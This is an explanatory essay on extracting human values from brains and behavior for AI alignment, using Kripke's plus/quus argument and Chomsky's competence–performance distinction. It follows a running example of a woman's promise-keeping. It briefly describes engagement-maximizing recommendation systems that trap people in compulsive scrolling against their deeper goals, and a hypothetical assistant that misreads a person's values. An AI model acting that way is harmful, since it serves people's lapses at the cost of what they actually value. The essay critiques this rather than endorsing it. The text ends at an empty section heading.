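# Telling a brain's decision rules from its errors: Kripke's quus problem and the competence–performance distinction

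## What does extracting values from a brain involve, and why do errors matter?

Value extraction is the attempt to work out what a person values from facts about their brain and behavior. It draws on the philosophy of mind and on metaethics, which asks what moral words mean and what could make a moral claim true. Some AI researchers also study it, because a designer who wants a machine to act on human values first has to find out what those values are.

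Some proposals for extracting a person's values start from the brain. A brain takes in information and produces choices, so it seems to carry out some procedure for choosing, and identifying that procedure ought to reveal the person's values. But people forget things, tire, and give in to temptations they later regret. A procedure that reproduces everything a person does also reproduces these mistakes, and nothing in it labels them as mistakes. Anyone who extracts values therefore has to separate the conduct that expresses them from the conduct that doesn't, and it is far from obvious what facts could determine which is which.

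### Rightness as something the brain computes

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early statement of the idea in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He begins with a small planning machine whose only job is to save a child's life. The machine searches forward from the actions open to it and marks every situation it could reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives and marks everything that leads to them. Where the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan, which it carries out. If the machine used the word "should", it would stand for the property of leading to the child's survival.

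Yudkowsky thinks human talk about what one should do works the same way, except that the property is much larger. It includes survival, happiness, justice, people's control over their own lives and much else, along with the arguments that would change the speaker's mind if the speaker heard them. People use this computation all day without knowing what is in it, and nobody can write it out.

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to argue that "right" does not mean whatever a brain ends up choosing. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still not be right, because "right" names one particular computation. Its result depends on whether anyone died, among much else, and the pill does not change that result. He might well kill someone, but then something other than morality would be controlling his actions. He adds that even without pills, people's decisions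 do not automatically match what is right.

To tell values from errors, the account must separate the computation that fixes a person's values from other influences on the person's behavior. A stranger's pill is fairly clearly one of those other influences. Fatigue is harder to classify because it comes from the person's own body, arrives most evenings, and affects the same brain that made the person's choices at noon. Appealing to the arguments that would move the person on reflection doesn't help much, since people also tire, lose the thread and fall for bad arguments while they reflect.

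Extracting values from a brain appeals to designers of AI goals because nobody has to list the values by hand. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) sets out a technical procedure for picking a brain's decision algorithm. Ku's motive is the hidden complexity of human values, since a list that misses one dimension of them could lead to a very bad outcome. In *Chalmers on Computation*, Ku describes the reductions the project relies on. Facts about ethics reduce to facts about people's decision algorithms, which reduce to computations that brains carry out, which reduce to physical processes.

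The more common approach infers values from behavior alone. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), AI researchers have largely adopted this approach without considering alternatives. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's choices and looks for the reward function (a numerical score for actions in situations) that those choices would maximize. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that this method assumes the person is approximately optimal, which they call a big limitation when the person is still learning. For example, someone who tries a dozen film genres before settling on thrillers did not love all of them. Even when the assumption holds, the method cannot recover the exact reward function. Assuming near-optimal choice also means assuming that errors are small or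 random. Facts about the brain might work better, because they could show how a choice came about as well as what it was.

### Algorithms, implementations and dispositions

An algorithm is a procedure of definite steps that turns inputs into outputs. One example is the column subtraction that children learn at school. The child starts at the right, subtracts the lower digit from the upper, borrowing from the next column if the upper digit is too small, then moves left and repeats. A decision algorithm takes beliefs, values and inputs and returns choices.

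The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes the mathematical theory of computation, which is abstract, from concrete computation in things such as computers and brains, and notes that the mathematics does not settle how the two relate. An implementation connects them through a mapping from physical states to the states of an algorithm that preserves how one state leads to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012) gives the exact condition in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. Let *f* be a mapping from the states, inputs and outputs of a physical system to those of the abstract machine. The system implements the machine if, for every rule of the machine that leads from state *S* and input *I* to state *S′* and output *O′*, being in any physical state that *f* maps to *S* and receiving any input that *f* maps to *I* reliably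 causes the system to enter a state that *f* maps to *S′* and produce an output that *f* maps to *O′*.

A lamp with a pull cord implements a machine with two states, on and off, whose only rule is that a pull switches the state. The lamp's physical states are positions of a ratchet, and each pull reliably moves the ratchet from one position to the other.

Chalmers wants this condition to be demanding, in response to John Searle's suggestion that a wall could count as running a word processor under a suitable interpretation. A machine whose state has 1,000 components with ten possible values each has 10^1000 possible states, and a system that implements it must make the right transition from every one. Very few physical systems will do so. But Chalmers accepts that one system implements many computations at once, and that there is no canonical mapping from an object to "the" computation it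 performs.

If the lamp ages and its switch sticks in cold weather, so that a pull does nothing, it no longer implements the simple machine by Chalmers's definition, because a pull no longer reliably changes its state. It does implement a slightly bigger machine that treats warm and cold pulls as different inputs, where a warm pull switches the lamp and a cold pull leaves it alone. Anyone would call the switch faulty, yet by the definition alone, the lamp implements a machine whose rule it never breaks. If "reliably" means "nearly always", the lamp still implements the simple machine, but only where cold weather is rare.

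A disposition is what a person or thing would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A sugar cube in a sealed jar is disposed to dissolve in water. The old lamp is disposed in July to stick in the cold, even if its owner throws it out in August. Dispositions cover far more cases than recorded behavior does, but they include dispositions to make errors.

### Slips and faulty rules

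The word "mistake" covers two different things, one of which is the slip. The psychologist Donald Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as an action that is not what the person intended. Norman looked at roughly 1,000 incidents. One everyday case is a drive to the fish store, which follows almost the same route as the drive home, apart from one turn. If the plan to make that turn is not active enough when the moment comes, the driver follows the habitual route and arrives home without fish. In another case, which Norman takes from William James, absent-minded people go upstairs to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and get into bed. People catch many slips as they make them, and Norman infers that some monitoring mechanism works separately from the one that selects the action.

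A person with a faulty rule follows it exactly but gets some answers that are wrong by an outside standard. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) studied such rules, which they called bugs, in children's subtraction, using computer programs that had diagnosed thousands of students' work. One child never borrows and takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so 81 − 38 comes out as 57 instead of 43. The same rule gives 51 for 73 − 24, instead of 49. It gives the correct answer, 53, for 85 − 32 because no column needs borrowing, so the fault does not show. Brown and VanLehn attribute a bug to a child only if it generates the answers to an entire test, including the wrong digits. A slip produces no such consistent pattern, so a child who knows how to borrow and once writes 42 for 81 − 38 may well write 43 the next time.

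For fishing trips and sums, it is fairly clear what makes the outcome a mistake. Norman's driver had an intention and could report it, and in Brown and VanLehn's example, arithmetic makes 57 wrong whatever the child thinks. Value extraction has no such standard to start from, because the aim is to discover the person's values, so we can't begin by judging the person's choices against them.

### Ana's promises

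Suppose Ana often makes small promises, such as to call a friend, return a book, or water a neighbor's plants. She keeps them when she is rested and breaks them when she is tired. Here are two rules she might be following.

- Rule K: keep promises.
- Rule T: keep promises unless tired.

On K, Ana makes an error on the tired evenings, because she has the rule and fails to carry it out, much as Norman's driver fails to turn off for the fish store. On T, she makes no error on those evenings, because the rule never required her to make the call then.

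Both rules can fit everything Ana does, but K fits only with a second claim. By itself, K implies that she will call her friend however tired she is, so we have to add that tiredness stops her from carrying K out. T needs no such addition. K with interference and T without it predict the same behavior every evening, so watching her for another year will not decide between them. Her dispositions will not decide it either, because the two accounts also agree about what she would do on evenings that never happen. As with the old lamp, a strict test of which rule her brain implements would favor T merely because T has the exception written into it, so her brain always satisfies it. Saul Kripke's "quus", an invented function that matches addition only for small numbers, raises the same problem even for addition.

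Most people would say that T describes Ana's weakness and K describes what she cares about. Their evidence would be that she apologizes the next morning and says she should have called, and in ordinary life that would settle the matter. But a stubborn defender of T can reply that the apology is more behavior from the same brain, and that Ana also follows a rule of apologizing to disappointed friends. It is also possible that T really is her rule, and a bad one, as her friend might think. But that is a criticism of Ana's values, and the task so far is only to discover them.

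The choice between K and T starts to matter once a machine acts on it. Suppose Ana has an AI assistant, and on Thursday she promises to call her friend at nine, after a long day. An assistant serving K would help her keep the promise, as she would want, perhaps by suggesting she move the call to Saturday morning, or by reminding her at ten to nine and dialing. An assistant serving T would see at nine that she is exhausted, conclude that the promise no longer binds, and not remind her, which isn't what Ana would want even though the assistant is serving T well.

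### Two ways to get a person wrong

An extractor can mistake an error for a value. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

Evans and colleagues give the example of Alice, who takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way, and eats there instead. They explain the detour by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay *d* counts for only 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. With *d* in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is 55. Yet $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is about 3.44 and 100/31 is about 3.23. In the same way, Alice prefers the cafe from a distance but the donuts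 when she is close to them. In a variant where the agent picks the donut store on two outings out of three, a model that omits this bias infers a preference for donuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, which is not much above even odds, and it does so only because they included temptation among the possible explanations.

Social media is a familiar example of the harm that follows. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, describe recommendation systems that maximize engagement and trap people in compulsive scrolling, at the expense of their deeper goals. A model that learns only from choices records this scrolling as something people want. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, make a similar complaint about late-night video, though they grant that researchers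 still dispute how much damage heavy use does. Economists have tried to repair such models by leaving out choices that people make under distorting conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to say which conditions distort, and that choices don't reveal this, since a person who puts career before relationships out of ambition makes the same choices as one who does so under social pressure.

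An extractor can also mistake a value for an error, which does a different kind of harm. Kazeev and Phan note that majorities in much of the world reject homosexuality, and that an AI system faithful to local opinion might treat same-sex attraction as a pathology. A value extractor that made the same judgment would classify a person's love for their partner as a malfunction and help the person overcome it. Kazeev and Phan want AI to follow people's aspirations instead of their flaws, and they face the objection that any standard for flaws reflects a particular culture. They answer that accuracy and competence have benchmarks outside anyone's preferences. They concede that values such as views on gender roles have no such benchmarks, and these are the cases where a mistaken diagnosis does the most damage.

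Reducing one of these dangers increases the other. An extractor that never discounts behavior as error will treat every compulsion as a value, and one that discounts freely will correct people who were not mistaken. The second error is also harder to protest, because a system that has classed a wish as a symptom can class the complaint as another symptom. Ana, for example, might have adopted T on purpose. Perhaps she once wore herself out over other people's plants and library books, decided that small promises lapse when she is exhausted, and told her friends so. The assistant that serves K would then press her in the evenings to make calls she had every right to skip.

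## How does Kripke's quus argument work?

The philosopher Saul Kripke set out the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He starts from a paradox in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953): a rule cannot determine what anyone should do, because any action accords with the rule under some interpretation. Kripke presents the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke" and does not endorse it himself. According to Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, nearly all the early commentators thought he had misread Wittgenstein. Philosophers then turned to the problem itself, which many thought they could not dismiss, whoever had first raised it. Verheggen describes it as still unresolved.

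### Plus and quus

Kripke tells the story about himself, but it works as well for Ana. Suppose she has done many sums, none of them involving a number as large as 57. Kripke keeps the limit low to make the arithmetic easy, but everyone has some limit, since nobody does more than finitely many sums in a lifetime. Someone now asks Ana for 68 + 57. She works it out and answers 125.

A skeptic tells her that she should have answered 5. The skeptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but suggests that Ana never used "plus" and "+" for addition. She used them for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

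- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10, and 112 for 56 and 56. They first differ when one of the numbers is 57, since 57 plus 1 is 58 and 57 quus 1 is 5. Ana has only ever added numbers below 57, so all her correct answers are correct for quus too. If she has always meant quus by "+" and wants to keep using it the same way, then 5 is the right answer to 57 + 1.

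Rechecking the sum will not help Ana answer the skeptic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is arithmetically correct because adding 68 and 57 gives 125, and it is metalinguistically correct only if Ana uses "+" to mean addition. The skeptic disputes only the metalinguistic claim.

Kripke calls the skeptic's suggestion wild and has no doubt that it is false. But if it is false, something about Ana must make it false, and the skeptic asks what that is. For Kripke, an answer must identify the fact that makes it true that she meant plus and not quus, and must also show why she is justified in answering "125".

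The skeptic begins by questioning what Ana meant in the past because doubting what her words mean now would leave the two of them without a common language to argue in. But if nothing made it true yesterday that she meant plus, nothing makes it true today either.

The argument also applies to words, as in Kripke's example of "table", which Verheggen repeats. Ana presumably did not think of the Eiffel Tower when she learned the word, so perhaps she has always meant "tabair", which applies to any table not found at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair found there. Rule T, on which Ana keeps promises unless she is tired, is a simple rule with an exception, like quus. But Ana has never met the sums covered by the exception in quus, whereas the exception in T covers most of her weekday evenings.

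### Instructions need interpreting too

Ana may protest that she never guessed a function from examples, but learned a method that settles what to do with new numbers. Kripke considers this reply and imagines that the directions are "engraved on my mind as on a slate". In his example, to add *x* and *y*, you count out *x* marbles in one heap and *y* in another, push the heaps together and count the result. Neither 57 nor 5 appears in these directions, so they seem to rule out quus.

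The skeptic then asks what Ana meant by "count". She has counted only finitely many heaps, so perhaps she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless someone formed it by joining two heaps, at least one of which held 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. All her past counting fits quounting, and anyone who follows the marble directions by quounting computes quus instead of plus.

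Ana could explain "count" with a further instruction, such as "say one number word for each marble, in the usual order, and give the last word as the answer." The skeptic will ask what she meant by "each" or "the usual order". If every instruction needs another to interpret it, the explanation never ends. If some instruction needs no interpretation, she has to say why it rules out deviant readings when the others don't, which is the question she began with.

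The column method from school doesn't answer the skeptic either. One of its steps is to carry the 1, but Ana has carried only on small sums, so the skeptic can propose a nonstandard meaning of "carry" that fits those sums. The same problem arises if the method is in her head and not on paper. Suppose a neuroscientist found a pattern in Ana's memory and translated it as "carry the 1". The translation gives the pattern a meaning, and the skeptic would ask what makes that translation correct.

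Paul Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that Kripke's challenge extends to thought in general. Any mental state with content has conditions under which it is correct or satisfied, and one can ask what gives it those conditions and not others. The answer cannot always be another thought, because the same question would arise about that thought.

Kripke's argument also applies to the intentions that Norman's definition of a slip relies on. A skeptic can ask what made the absent-minded driver intend to go to the fish store, rather than to go there unless the familiar route took over. If the intention was the conditional one, the driver did as intended. Nobody believes the driver had that conditional intention, but extracting values from a brain requires knowing which facts make this false.

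Most adults' brains probably do small sums the way a calculator does, without reading instructions. If Ana's brain works this way, instructions can't settle which rule she is following, and we are left with how her brain responds, or would respond, to questions. (Kripke has a separate argument about machines, based on the fact that they break down.) A feeling can't settle it either, because even if Ana had a particular sensation whenever she added, it would not determine what she should answer for 68 + 57.

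### Missing knowledge and missing facts

Someone who cannot say which rule Ana followed may be missing a fact, or there may be no fact to know. If the owner of an old safe dies and nobody remembers the combination, the lock still has one, and a locksmith could find it by taking the door apart. But Shakespeare never says how many coins are in Hamlet's purse, so there is no number to find, even for a scholar who had every manuscript and letter he wrote.

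The skeptic claims that Ana's meaning plus resembles the coins. This is easy to miss because the skeptic keeps asking her to justify herself, which sounds like a demand for proof. But Kripke lets her cite any facts, including facts about her behavior, experiences or brain, and the skeptic assumes that she remembers everything and reasons faultlessly.

Kripke's skeptic gives the person under challenge complete access to every fact about their past behavior, mental life and physical history. Boghossian takes this as a sign that the problem is not about knowledge. A skeptic about knowledge says that our powers are too weak to find out the truth, but if someone with complete access still can't point to anything that makes "plus" right and "quus" wrong, ignorance cannot be the reason. Blackburn (1984) similarly says that the purpose of this sort of skepticism is to make us reconsider what kind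 of fact we took ourselves to be talking about.

Hannah Ginsborg disagrees with the usual reading. As Verheggen summarizes her view, the skeptical problem starts with knowledge, because someone who cannot know that "125" conforms to her earlier uses of "+" does not understand the sign, and so means nothing by it. Ginsborg replies to the skeptic that a person can know how to go on from earlier uses without knowing what those uses meant. This may well answer the skeptic for Ana, but it is less useful to someone else who has to write down which rule she has.

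The argument has a gap on either reading. Even if nothing on the list settles what Ana meant, there could still be a fact about what she meant if the list is incomplete. Ana could say that her having meant plus is itself a fact about her, and that it does not reduce to any other. Kripke concedes that this reply may be irrefutable, but he calls it desperate because it leaves unexplained how a state of a finite mind can already contain the answers to endlessly many sums, and how she could be directly aware of such a state. Boghossian finds the reply less objectionable, and he himself holds that there are facts about meaning that do not reduce to facts of other kinds.

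So the skeptic has a strong case only for a conditional claim: if facts about meaning must consist in facts about use, experience or the brain, it is hard to find any that determine what someone means. Even that claim is a problem for extracting values, because an extractor starts from facts of exactly those kinds. Saying that Ana's valuing promises is a further fact, which no measurements of these facts add up to, does not help the extractor. Better brain scanners would not help either if a scanner cannot record that further fact.

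Kripke does not accept the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word, which he calls "insane and intolerable". His own solution appeals to the speaker's community.

### Three problems for dispositions

Most people who hear about quus soon reply that, although nobody had asked Ana for 68 + 57 before today, she would have said 125 if asked yesterday. She was already disposed to give that answer, whereas someone who meant quus would have been disposed to say 5. This suggests that to mean plus is to be disposed to give the sum when asked for *x* + *y*, and to mean quus is to be disposed to give the quum (Kripke's word for the result of quus). The theory distinguishes plus from quus as first defined. Kripke's objections to it are known as the finitude, error and normativity problems.

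The finitude problem is that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many sums, while addition has an answer for infinitely many. Reading out a ten-billion-digit number at one digit a second would take more than 300 years. Ana is not disposed to give the sum of two such numbers, because she would die before the end of the question. The skeptic can therefore define a new quus that agrees with plus for every pair of numbers small enough for Ana to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for all other pairs. Her dispositions fit the new quus as well as they fit plus. The natural reply is that she would give the sum if she had a bigger brain and a longer life, and much of the later debate is about whether anyone is entitled to say so.

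The error problem is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates it with Smith, who regularly makes mistakes in carrying. Suppose that Smith never carries. Asked for 19 + 19, Smith adds 9 and 9, writes the 8, forgets the 1, adds 1 and 1, and answers 28. We want to say that Smith means addition and got the sum wrong. But if Smith's dispositions to answer determine what Smith means, then Smith's "+" means addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer. The theory therefore implies that Smith almost never gets a sum wrong.

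To set aside Smith's mistaken dispositions and read his meaning from the rest, a defender of the theory would first need to know which ones are mistaken, and that depends on what Smith means. Sums like 23 + 45 don't help, because they require no carrying and both functions give 68. An isolated slip is less of a problem, because the theory could go by Smith's usual answers, but it counts his regular errors as correct.

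Smith resembles Brown and VanLehn's child who never borrows. Arithmetic shows that 28 is not the sum of 19 and 19, but it doesn't show whether Smith was trying to add. So we can't tell from arithmetic alone whether 28 is a slip, the output of a faulty rule for addition, or a correct answer to some other question.

Henry Jackman points out in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that the possibility of error affects past answers as much as dispositions. If we can learn nothing about meaning from a disposition because it might be mistaken, then we can learn nothing from past answers either, since they might all have been mistakes. The skeptic could then claim that Ana always meant "fuss", a function that gives zero for any two numbers, and got nearly every sum of her life wrong. In his own story, Kripke instead treats her past answers as fixed points and asks only how to continue from them.

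Jackman concludes that both past answers and dispositions count toward what a person means, though neither is infallible. A disposition is a mistake when it conflicts with others that are more firmly entrenched. Someone who calls a raccoon a "cat" in bad light will call it a raccoon close up, and we should trust the close-up judgment. On this view, Smith's answer of 28 is a mistake if Smith would take it back after counting out two heaps of 19 marbles. This is a sensible way to treat Smith, but it gives up the simple theory, because meaning no longer consists in any one set of dispositions. It also leaves open how to decide which dispositions are entrenched, and what to do about a person whose errors are entrenched too.

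The normativity problem is that a rule concerns what a person should answer, while a disposition concerns only what the person would answer. If Ana means plus by "+", she should say 125 to accord with what she means, but she may not say it, since she may be distracted or in a hurry. Nor does the fact that she would say 125 imply that she should. Kripke writes that the relation of meaning to future action "is normative, not descriptive", and he thinks that nearly all objections to the dispositional theory come down to this problem.

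The normativity problem is separate from the finitude and error problems. Those two would not arise for a being that lived forever, had unlimited memory and had never been disposed to get a sum wrong, because its dispositions would match addition everywhere. If its dispositions changed one day and it answered 5 to 68 + 57, the answer would be surprising given its history. Kripke's complaint is that this would not be enough to make the answer a mistake, and that a theory based only on dispositions cannot explain what would.

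Philosophers disagree about how much "should" means here. Almost everyone accepts a weak version, on which words have conditions of correct use, so that "green" is true of green things and not others. A stronger version says that meaning something by a word puts the speaker under an obligation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry lists many philosophers who reject it. On the weak version, the normativity problem adds little to the error problem, since a theory only has to sort answers into correct and incorrect, which the dispositional theory fails to do for Smith. On the strong version, a theory that sorted every answer properly would still have to explain why Ana ought to give the correct ones.

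### From sums to choices

Each problem has a counterpart for someone who wants to read Ana's decision algorithm from her brain.

The finitude problem has a counterpart in the choices that Ana never faces. Most of these cause no trouble because she has dispositions about them anyway. For example, no one has asked her to look after a snake for a month, but she would say no if asked. Other choices are too large for her to have any disposition about. A choice might have more options than she could read in a lifetime, or depend on a policy's detailed effects on each of eight billion people. She might react to a summary, but her reaction would depend on who wrote the summary. Her dispositions don't settle how her rule extends to the choice itself. With sums, this gap is harmless in practice because nobody needs Ana to add numbers of ten billion digits. But a machine that acts on her values might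 be able to survey options that she could not, and then somebody would need to know what her values imply about them.

Ana's habitual lapses are the counterpart of the error problem. If she had forgotten one phone call in ten years, any sensible observer would call it a slip. But she breaks small promises whenever she is tired, about as regularly as Smith drops the 1. A method that infers her rule from her dispositions will therefore return T. Arithmetic at least suggests another function that Smith may have been aiming at, but Ana's case has no such guide.

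In Ana's case, the normativity problem is the gap between what she would do and what she should do by her own standards. A perfect forecast of her Thursday might predict that she will come home at eight, fall asleep on the sofa at ten to nine and not call her friend. Even if the forecast included every neuron, it could still leave open whether, in doing so, she fails at something that matters to her.

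The dispute over the strength of "should" matters less for values than for words. One can reasonably hold that meaning plus by "+" puts nobody under any obligation. It is much harder to believe that Ana could value keeping her promises without this having any bearing on what she should do on Thursday by her own standards.

### Rivals that make no difference

The skeptic can always produce another rival rule, so an extractor who had to refute them all would never finish. But many rivals don't need refuting. For example, rule K has Ana keep her promises, and a bent version has her keep all of them except those she made more than 500 years ago. Ana won't live long enough to keep or break a promise that old. As long as nobody acts for her after her death, the two rules recommend the same act in every case that can arise, so it makes no practical difference which one she has.

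The problem remains for a philosopher who wants to know what makes it true that Ana values promise-keeping. If quus differs from plus only at numbers that nobody could ever add, her dispositions don't determine which of the two she means, even though which one she means was supposed to be a plain fact about her. Jackman grants that the finitude objection raises a real issue, but doubts that it leads to conclusions that deserve to be called skepticism. He seems to be right if all that matters is how to treat Ana.

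K and T, by contrast, recommend different acts at nine on Thursday, even though K with interference fits Ana's conduct as well as T does. An extractor therefore has to compare what rival rules recommend, even when they predict the same conduct. This is awkward because scientific evidence usually consists of agreement and disagreement in prediction.

A skeptic may object that this comparison takes too much for granted, because the word "promise" in K could be reinterpreted as easily as "plus". But the extractor has to write the candidate rules in some language, just as the skeptic has to use one to define quus. Boghossian quotes Kripke defending his own account in the same way. Kripke grants that a participant in some other form of life might read the words of the account in a quus-like way, but says this is no objection unless he is not allowed to use language at all. The extractor's problem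 is narrower than Kripke's, because the extractor takes the meaning of its own words as given and only has to find which of the rules they express belongs to Ana. This rules out quus-like readings of "promise" but does not help to choose between K and T.

Which cases can arise also depends on who is acting and for how long. The rule "keep promises until the year 2100, and break them after that" is an idle rival as long as only a calendar assistant acts on Ana's values. It stops being idle if she leaves money in a trust with instructions to act as she would have wanted, and the trust is still running in 2101. Similarly, rules that differ only over choices too large for Ana to grasp are idle until something that can make such choices acts on her behalf. A rival that an extractor could safely ignore for a household assistant may therefore not be safe to ignore for a more capable system.

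When the remaining rival rules disagree about cases that can be checked, as K and T do, a cautious designer might have the assistant ask Ana. If it asks on Thursday at noon, she will probably say she wants the reminder. If it asks at nine in the evening, she may tell it to leave her alone. To decide which answer reflects her values, the designer must already know whether tiredness interferes with her rule or is part of it.

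## Does the competence–performance distinction separate a rule from its errors?

Linguists face much the same question about every speaker they study. People stammer, lose track of what they were saying and abandon sentences halfway, but a grammar of English leaves all this out and gives the rules that English speakers know. The linguist Noam Chomsky gave the classic justification for this in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), where he distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. If this distinction can separate a speaker's rules from their errors, it might also separate Ana's rule about promises from her evenings on the sofa.

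Chomsky's linguist describes an ideal speaker, who lives among people who all speak alike and knows their language perfectly. This speaker is unaffected by "such grammatically irrelevant conditions as memory limitations, distractions, shifts of attention and interest", and makes no errors in applying what he knows. Performance would directly reflect competence only for this imaginary person. What real people say depends on their competence and many other factors.

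Competence in this sense is a system of rules that a speaker has mastered, usually without being able to state them. People can be wrong about their own rules, just as they can be wrong about how their eyes work. A grammar specifies which sentences the language contains and how their parts fit together, but not the steps by which anyone produces them. A separate theory has to explain how speakers with limited time and memory use that knowledge. Chomsky allows that a person's dispositions are evidence about competence, but he denies that they constitute it. So a disposition to make errors does not automatically become part of the rule, whereas the simple dispositional theory included such errors in the rule and therefore counted Smith's sums without carrying as correct.

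### Clauses inside clauses

The best-known use of the distinction concerns sentences that have clauses nested in the middle. These four grow out of one of Chomsky's examples:

- The man is my friend.
- The man who the boy pointed out is my friend.
- The man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is my friend.
- The man who the boy who the students who the teacher taught recognized pointed out is my friend.

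Each sentence adds a relative clause after a noun in the previous one. The grammar does not limit how many times this can be done, so it allows the fourth sentence and also one with forty levels. People can handle far fewer levels. Craun and Freedle (1969) note in *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids* that in earlier studies, people typically rejected sentences with more than one level as ungrammatical and often could not work out what they meant.

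Chomsky says that such sentences are grammatical but not acceptable. An acceptable sentence sounds natural, and people understand it at once, without pencil and paper. Acceptability belongs to performance, and grammar is only one of the many things it depends on.

His main explanation is memory. A reader of the third sentence has to remember the man, the boy and the students until the verbs arrive, and then match them in reverse order. The students recognized the boy, the boy pointed out the man, and the man is my friend. "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" is easier because each noun gets its verb before the next noun arrives, so the sentence could go on indefinitely. Chomsky also cites a mathematical result that a well-designed device with a fixed amount of memory can process sentences of the cat-and-rat kind at any length, but clauses nested in the middle will eventually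 exceed its memory, however large.

Experiments broadly support this. In 1964 the psychologists Miller and Isard documented how hard people find it to remember sentences with many nested clauses. Later researchers used a pairing task that made similar demands on memory. With each added level, people's recall scores fell at about the same rate as their comprehension scores, and they forgot the order of the items rather than the items themselves. Overloaded short-term memory seemed enough to explain the difficulty.

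It is less clear how the overload happens. Chomsky suggested that clauses nested inside clauses of the same type might cause extra trouble because listeners find it hard to start a mental procedure while they are still carrying it out. But when psychologists tested comprehension, untrained readers did not seem to be interrupting one procedure with another. They took the sentences for faulty versions of sentences with a single nested clause.

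Reducing the load on memory also helps. A reader who draws a line from each noun to its verb on paper can work out who recognized whom in the third sentence, and other readers will get the same answer. The paper stores the words but adds no information about English, so the reader must already have known how such sentences fit together and lacked only the memory to apply that knowledge.

### Could the limit belong to the grammar?

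An opponent could still argue that the limit is part of the rules. Perhaps English speakers have a rule that forbids a second nested clause unless they have pencil and paper. This rule is related to the ordinary rule for relative clauses as T is to K.

Chomsky replies that nobody could write a reasonable rule that bans all and only the sentences people find unacceptable. His example is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up." English allows speakers to split "call up", as in "I called him up", and to describe a man at length, but the combination is clumsy. A limit on how often a speaker may use a rule will not catch such cases either, because the trouble can come from several different rules used once each. The bad sentences all burden the listener, and no single rule is responsible for that.

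The experiments also count against a grammatical ban on a second level. Under such a ban, we would expect people to do well with one level and then fail abruptly. In the pairing task, they made errors even with one level, and their recall then declined without a sudden collapse.

A gradual decline fits equally well with a more serious rival view, on which the mind has no separate grammar for memory to interfere with. Connectionist models are networks of simple units that adjust the strength of their connections with experience. Tsohatzidis (2020) points out in *Grammars as objects of knowledge* that such models have shown in many cases that a system can produce behavior that fits a set of rules without consulting any representation of them. The ability to handle nested clauses might simply fade with depth in such a network. The grammar with unlimited depth would then be the linguist's tidy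 description of what the network does at shallow depths.

What people can do with a pencil is some evidence against this rival, since it suggests that they know more about the sentences than they can use at normal speed. It is not decisive, because a reader with a pencil may be reasoning consciously from simpler sentences, as one might solve a puzzle, rather than using the ability they use in conversation. No one has enough paper or time to test a sentence with a million levels, either. The evidence shows that a limit on memory makes people stumble at two or three levels, but it leaves open whether the rule behind their performance has a limit.

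### Errors that more time doesn't cure

Brown and VanLehn's child who never borrows is a different case, because the child will still answer 57 to 81 − 38 when given plenty of time and paper. In Chomsky's terms, the child's competence includes the faulty rule, and the child performs it correctly by answering 57. The distinction can therefore separate a rule from slips in carrying it out, but it can't separate faulty rules from correct ones.

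We also can't tell a faulty rule from a slip just by how regular the errors are. Chomsky says that his ideal speaker makes no errors, "random or characteristic", in applying the rules, so he assigns even errors that a person makes again and again to performance. Suppose two people like Smith both answer 28 to 19 + 19 every time. One never learned to carry. The other learned, but always loses track of the 1 while writing down the 8. If a teacher prints a small box above the tens column for the carried digit, the one who loses the 1 will probably improve, and the one who never learned to carry will leave the box empty.

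Brown and VanLehn's theory of where subtraction bugs come from allows for wrong answers that are neither slips nor the output of a stable faulty rule. A child who has learned only part of the procedure gets stuck when a column calls for the missing part, and patches the procedure to get past the obstacle. For 81 − 38, the child might take the smaller digit from the larger, which gives 57, or write 0 in the ones column, which gives 50. The child could use one patch throughout a test and another the following week. The half-learned procedure would then be stable, but the child would have no settled rule for 81 − 38.

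Ana could be like this child. Perhaps she learned to keep her promises but never settled what to do when she is exhausted, so she improvises. One week she lets the phone ring, the next she sends a text, and the week after that she makes the call despite being tired. Neither K nor T would then describe her. An extractor built on the assumption that she follows one of them would attribute to her a rule she does not have, and its choice between them would make a practical difference every evening she was tired.

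### Kripke's challenge and Chomsky's reply

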